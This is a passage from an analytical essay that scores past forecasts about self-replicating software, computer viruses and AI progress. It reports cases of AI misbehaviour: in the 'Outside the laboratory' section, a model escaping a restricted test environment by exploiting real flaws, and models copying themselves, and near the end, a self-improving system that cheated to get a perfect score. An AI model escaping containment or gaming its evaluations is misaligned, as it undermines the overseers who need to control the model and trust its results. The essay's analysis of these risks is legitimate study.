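| Small models match GLM-5.2 at replication, if past progress continues | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Small self-replicating models "may be possible soon after" | None | Too vague to score |
| AI brings elite exploits within reach of ordinary hackers (superforecasters) | 2029 | Not yet due |
| The same (experts) | 2031 | Not yet due |
| The internet becomes an ecology of attacking and defending agents (Clark) | None | Too vague to score |

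The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and its median is a weak forecast to score. If the threshold is reached before the median date, the group as a whole was too cautious, but some respondents may still have been right. The survey also concerns people who use AI to write worms. Those worms need not contain any AI, so the threshold could be reached without a model copying itself.

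Respondents also estimated that the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 would roughly triple if this ability were widely available. The ability was not widely available, so the year's events can't test the estimate.

### Outside the laboratory

By December 2026 nobody had documented an AI system obtaining computers outside an experiment and running copies of itself on them without human help. Attempts to combine copying with a remote model in malware such as PROMPTFLUX had failed. The Toronto worm had never run outside its isolated network. Palisade's chain came closest because it crossed four countries on rented machines, but all its targets belonged to the experiment.

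AI systems have, however, escaped environments where their developers meant to keep them. Air and colleagues describe an incident in which Claude Mythos found and exploited real flaws and escaped a restricted test environment, but did not copy its weights. Anthropic later identified four incidents during cybersecurity tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

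A search like that is possible only because Anthropic runs its own models and keeps the transcripts. Nobody has such records for open-weight models, because anyone can run them privately. They are also the only models known to have copied themselves. The lack of a reported case is good evidence that no large outbreak has occurred, since someone would probably have noticed the infected machines and network traffic. It is much weaker evidence that no copies are running on a few neglected devices.

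## Which kinds of reasoning held up and which failed

Zhou and Freeman assume in their forecast about small models that progress will continue at its past rate. Peter Tippett made the same assumption about virus infections in 1991 and was badly wrong, while Farmer and Belin made it about computer hardware in 1990 and were right. No kind of argument was always reliable, but some did much better than others.

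### Sorting the forecasts

The table groups the main forecasts by the reasoning that their authors mostly relied on.

| Reasoning | Held | Held by a different route | Failed | Not yet due, or too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that something is possible | Machines can build copies of themselves; viruses and defences will coexist | None | Virus detection will be useless in practice | None |
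| Model fitted to measurements | Boot viruses will outlast file viruses; outbreaks will outrun human response | A worm can reach its targets in about fifteen minutes; defence will become automatic | None | Worms that reach a million machines in under 30 seconds |
| Extrapolation of hardware trends | Brain-scale computers by about 2025 | More computing will bring more machine-made inventions | None | Human-level intelligence between 2007 and 2037 |
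| Extrapolation of infection counts | None | None | A monthly attack at most companies with 400 or more PCs by the end of 1991 | Up to 8 million PCs affected within two years |
| Analogy with biological history | A varied network will favour organisms with senses | People will grow artificial intelligence | A digital Cambrian explosion; very large programs will need evolution | Evolving programs will fill the world's networks; machines will become supreme |
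| Argument from economic incentive | Companies will charge for each use of computing; pricing programs will race for speed | Software agents will run people's errands | Billions of trading agents by about 2010 | Artificial life is unavoidable; programs will spend their profits on copies of themselves |
| Leap from one demonstration to a worldwide outcome | Viruses will take little expertise to write | None | Useful viruses in general use; mobile agents at major websites within a few years; products bred from Tierra | Artificial life by 2000 |

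Fourteen forecasts came true in some way and eight failed. Those based on models fitted to measurements did best, with four successes and no failures. Those that extrapolated from a single demonstration did worst, with one success and three failures. These numbers are too small to prove much, and sorting the forecasts by type of reasoning takes judgement because most forecasters used more than one argument. Some forecasts were also easier than others. IBM's prediction about boot viruses looked one year ahead and continued an existing trend, whereas the failed extrapolations from a single demonstration required a great many people to adopt something new.

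Jeffrey Kephart's record allows a fairer comparison because the forecaster stays the same. At IBM in the 1990s, he forecast well using regular counts of infections. His prediction of billions of trading agents within a decade was not based on such counts, and it failed. His narrower forecasts about how pricing programs would behave came from simulations and did well. This is only one person, but it suggests that the method mattered as well as the forecaster's ability.

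Some forecasts did better or worse than their type would suggest. IBM's equation for the spread of computer viruses came from the study of disease, so it was also an analogy with biology. It was useful because the researchers could compare it with real infections and look for a better model when it didn't match. Ray couldn't check his idea of a digital Cambrian explosion this way. Only his analogy about senses in a varied network held, and it was also the only one that could be tested on real machines within a few years.

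Cohen's forecast that viruses and defences would coexist held up, and it followed closely from what he had proved. He drew a bad forecast from the same proof by also assuming that a detector which sometimes fails is hardly worth having. He also made the only successful generalisation from a single example, when he wrote a virus in eight hours and inferred that others could write one too. One example is good evidence that others can write viruses, but much weaker evidence that people will want useful ones, because demand depends on the alternatives.

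Reasoning from incentives worked better for predicting what people would want than how or when they would get it. Farmer and Belin's claim that artificial life is unavoidable has this weakness, because an incentive can exist for centuries before anyone can act on it. *Futurism's Track Record* describes a similar pattern in technology forecasts generally, with futurists far better at judging what is feasible than at judging timing or social consequences. This is an impression from reading many old predictions, not a count, but the table fits it. The claims about von Neumann's machine and the fifteen-minute worm, which held up, were about what could work, while most of the failed predictions were about what people would adopt and when.

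### The hardware forecast

Farmer and Belin considered hardware and software separately, and thought hardware much easier to predict. They reasoned as follows, citing Moravec for the details:

1. A human brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at about 100 bits a second, so it handles about 10¹² bits a second.
2. Computing power had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, which means doubling every two years.
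3. If this continued, computers would match the brain by about 2025.

They did not give a speed for the computers of 1990, but their other figures imply one. Thirty-five years of growth at this rate is a factor of 1,000^(35/20), or about 180,000. Dividing 10¹² by that gives about 5.6 million bits a second. That seems low even for a desktop computer of the time, so growth at this rate would probably have reached 10¹² bits a second before the predicted date.

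Hardware passed Farmer and Belin's estimate of the brain's processing speed, 10¹² bits a second, earlier than predicted. The supercomputer ASCI Red reached 10¹² operations a second in 1996, and graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars did so in 2008. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. Even if each operation counts as only one bit, that is 1,000 times their estimate for the brain. Farmer and Belin also estimated that the brain stores 100 bits per neuron, or 125 gigabytes in total. Two H100s have more memory than that.

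The brain figure is the doubtful part. Biologists now put the number of neurons at about 86 billion, and each has thousands of connections that may do some of the computing. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec instead estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to do the work of the retina, and ten thousand times as many, or 10¹³ a second, to do the work of the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. By the retina estimate he was right, since a graphics card that sold for $1,599 in 2022 performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second.

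Farmer and Belin pointed out that a thousandfold error in the brain figure would move the date by only twenty years. A single H100 matches even a brain figure a thousand times larger, so the forecast held. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University reported plans for a machine with 100,000 Nvidia processors at Argonne National Laboratory (CSET, 2025). If each processor were only as fast as an H100, the machine would perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

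The date was much more sensitive to the growth rate, as the next table shows. The table starts from the 1990 speed that Farmer and Belin's figures imply.

| Assumption | Year in which computers match the brain |
|---|---|
| Farmer and Belin's figures | 2025 |
| The brain needs 10 times as much computing | 2032 |
| The brain needs 1,000 times as much computing | 2045 |
| Hardware improves only 100-fold every twenty years | 2042 |
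| The brain needs 1,000 times as much, and hardware improves only 100-fold every twenty years | 2072 |

A 100-fold improvement instead of a 1,000-fold one over the same period means doubling every three years instead of every two. That small change delays the date by 17 years, almost as much as a thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain. Growth could easily have slowed, because individual processors stopped getting faster at the old rate in the mid-2000s. Chip designers kept total computing power rising by running many processors in parallel, which happens to suit neural networks very well.

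Farmer and Belin thought the computers of 1990 might already be powerful enough to simulate the information processing in a bacterium, and that software was the greater obstacle to artificial life. They did not know whether the software needed a few theoretical breakthroughs or a long series of small, specialised discoveries, and said the latter would delay artificial life considerably. They had not said that matching the brain's speed would produce artificial life or human-level intelligence, and it did not. Cheap brain-scale hardware arrived in 2008, but capable AI models came only in the 2020s, which supports their caution. Hardware was a reasonable guide to when such software might become possible, but not to when anyone would write or train it.

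### What studies of past forecasts found

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, from a collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

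That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala read as "expert" recorded how each person had reached the prediction. The 62 "expert" predictions were those that relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Some people, including Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

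When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field, the groups differed. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The data are sparse and don't show which group was more accurate. But overall, the predictions differed by fifty years or more, so many of them must be wrong.

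The correction does not affect their explanation of why it is hard to predict when AI will arrive. Experts do well when they get quick feedback, and someone predicting human-level AI may wait decades for any. Quick feedback also helps to explain IBM's success, since its researchers saw new infection figures every quarter. A later paper by the same researchers and a colleague, summarised by Armstrong in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that models did better than expert judgement, as in the table above.

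Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, and progress by insight. People can predict grind fairly well, but hardly anyone can predict when an insight will come. For example, they said nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would be solved. Arguments of the form "Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of components on a chip), hence AI" work only if AI needs no new insight, and many forecasters never defended that assumption. Farmer and Belin avoided this mistake by treating software separately.

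Two reviews from 2022 looked at futurists more generally and reached opposite conclusions. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) reported a study he had commissioned from Arb Research. He chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, to avoid picking people famous for good predictions, and used only their nonfiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of what they had written, and scored hundreds of predictions, mostly for 30 or more years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

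Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, gave much lower scores to people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists: 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Kurzweil and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. Admirers had credited Kurzweil with 86% on the same predictions. For comparison, Luu also looked at people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against extreme claims. Luu chose this second group from memory, which favours people known for being right.

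Much of the disagreement comes from how predictions are scored. Suppose 40 of 100 predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses. Karnofsky left out near misses, which would give a score of 50%, while Luu counted them as wrong, which would give 40%. Luu also refused to score some statements that Arb had marked as correct, such as a prediction that something "may well" happen. The success rate for the forecasts in the first table depends on scoring too. It is 64% (14 of 22) if forecasts that held by a different route count as successes, and 41% (9 of 22) if they don't.

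Luu acknowledged that the three writers would still do much better than the futurists under stricter rules, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. Asimov and the other two writers may have made better or easier predictions. Karnofsky conceded that there is no clear standard for a good score, because what counts as good depends on how hard the predictions were.

Luu's explanation of the failures is more useful than the percentages. The least accurate futurists applied one or two big ideas, often exponential growth, to every subject and did not study their own mistakes. Even a correct trend could lead to a wrong conclusion. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but concluded that homes would have many of them. The most accurate futurists knew their subjects in detail, and IBM's researchers and Bontchev fit that description well. Detailed knowledge was not always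 enough, though, since Langton and Farmer knew a great deal about artificial life and still expected Tierra to fail.

Karnofsky argued that modern forecasts of AI deserve more trust than Asimov's because the forecasters state probabilities and spend far longer on them. He had an interest in the answer because he was a co-head of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded much of this work. One model he relied on, Bio Anchors, follows Moravec in using biology to estimate how much computing AI needs. It gave about a 50% chance by 2055 of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

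Luu objected that the result depended mostly on one number, the future price of computing, which someone without deep knowledge of chips had chosen. The model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI if computing got no cheaper, and 88% if it was free and unlimited. Luu is right that a detailed model can make a guess look like a measurement, but when a model shows how much the result depends on one guess, readers at least know what to check.

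### Forecasts of AI autonomy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the group's latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. They expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

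Their main evidence was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR studied the company for 11 weeks, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR found that the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup.

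Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They started with a speedup of 1.9, which is 0.9 above the normal rate of 1, and added 80% of that 0.9, or 0.72, to the normal rate. The same calculation would give 1.08, hardly any acceleration, if the true speedup were 1.1, and 2.52 if it were 2.9. The 80% is also a guess, and METR's public report left out the evidence for its view that growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup.

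From this starting point the group made several forecasts:

| What they extended or modelled | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's research tasks, by how far AI has automated them | Late 2027 |
| The research speedup gained with each point of test score | July or December 2027 |
| Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
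| A simple model of AI improving AI | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

These predictions are mostly extrapolations, plus two models of how AI might speed up its own development. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several depend on the same company's recent data. An exponential curve badly overestimated the growth of virus incidents in IBM's sample. But the group's first method extends a straight line, which is more cautious and would have predicted IBM's numbers better.

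In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded every case that did not match METR's estimate. That is reasonable if the estimate is right, but such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt either the estimate or the model. They discuss why their model went wrong and say they could not reach strong conclusions.

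They get regular feedback, which most early forecasters did not. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in one of their own methods, extrapolating from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

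The forecasts have moved a lot as a result. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast that moves this much in three months could easily move again.

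Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. On November 27, he and Kokotajlo talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about their differing views (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They mainly disagree about whether AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computers, through a feedback loop that could fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

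Erdil argues that we need better evidence of the feedback loop. This is a good reason to doubt an early date, but it doesn't by itself support a particular late one. The argument resembles both Spafford's scepticism about evolving viruses, which was right for decades, and Langton and Farmer's warning to Ray, which proved wrong on the first night that Tierra ran.

The two forecasts are closer than they sound, as Patel noted. Patel summarised Erdil's chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 as about 20%. Suppose Kokotajlo's is 60%. Kokotajlo would then have given such AI three times the probability that Erdil did, while Erdil would have given its failure to arrive by then twice the probability that Kokotajlo did (80% against 40%). Either result would favour one of them without proving the other's reasoning wrong.

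Erdil also made some predictions for 2027 that will be easier to check. He expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. The Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to score because it depends on what a company would choose in a situation that may never arise. The forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues are urging the industry to slow down, and if companies do, nobody will learn whether the date was right.

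Other recent forecasts count for less than the same number of independent ones would, because many people changed their minds after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of these changes, including a warning from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. He gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

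### Whether the old record still applies

People who expect rapid progress can argue that the old forecasts failed because software could not yet improve software, so their failure is poor evidence about current systems. Most early attempts to make software change itself failed because the code was brittle, and language models have largely removed that obstacle. They write and repair working code, which Farmer and Belin thought artificial life would require.

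Insights may also be easier to get. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*), which Armstrong and Sotala had used as their example of an insight whose date nobody could predict. If AI can produce insights when people give it enough computing, some advances that used to be unpredictable now depend on work and money. But nobody seems to have predicted the date of this proof, so it doesn't show that insights have become easy to forecast.

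In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argued that AI research is unusually well suited to automation because computers can check much of the work. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it learns a new video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements on one task also tend to carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for images and much else. Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated OpenAI's GPT-3 from GPT-6.

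The AI researcher Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is choosing measures that a system can't satisfy by cheating. Fitness functions have long had this problem, and one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by cheating. Patel's measures are harder to cheat on than the one it cheated on, but they do not cover everything people want from AI. Patel conceded that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems still could not edit the podcast's videos.

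Two other obstacles remain even with better code, because they depend little on how well programs can rewrite themselves: defenders remove unwanted programs, and owners decide which programs to copy. Both still apply to AI systems that would spread or earn money without permission, so the old record remains a useful guide for forecasts about those systems. They apply much less to research inside an AI company, where the owners supply the computers and want the work to go faster. The closest precedents for that research are Eurisko and Tierra, which both improved quickly and then stalled, but neither could write a working program on request.
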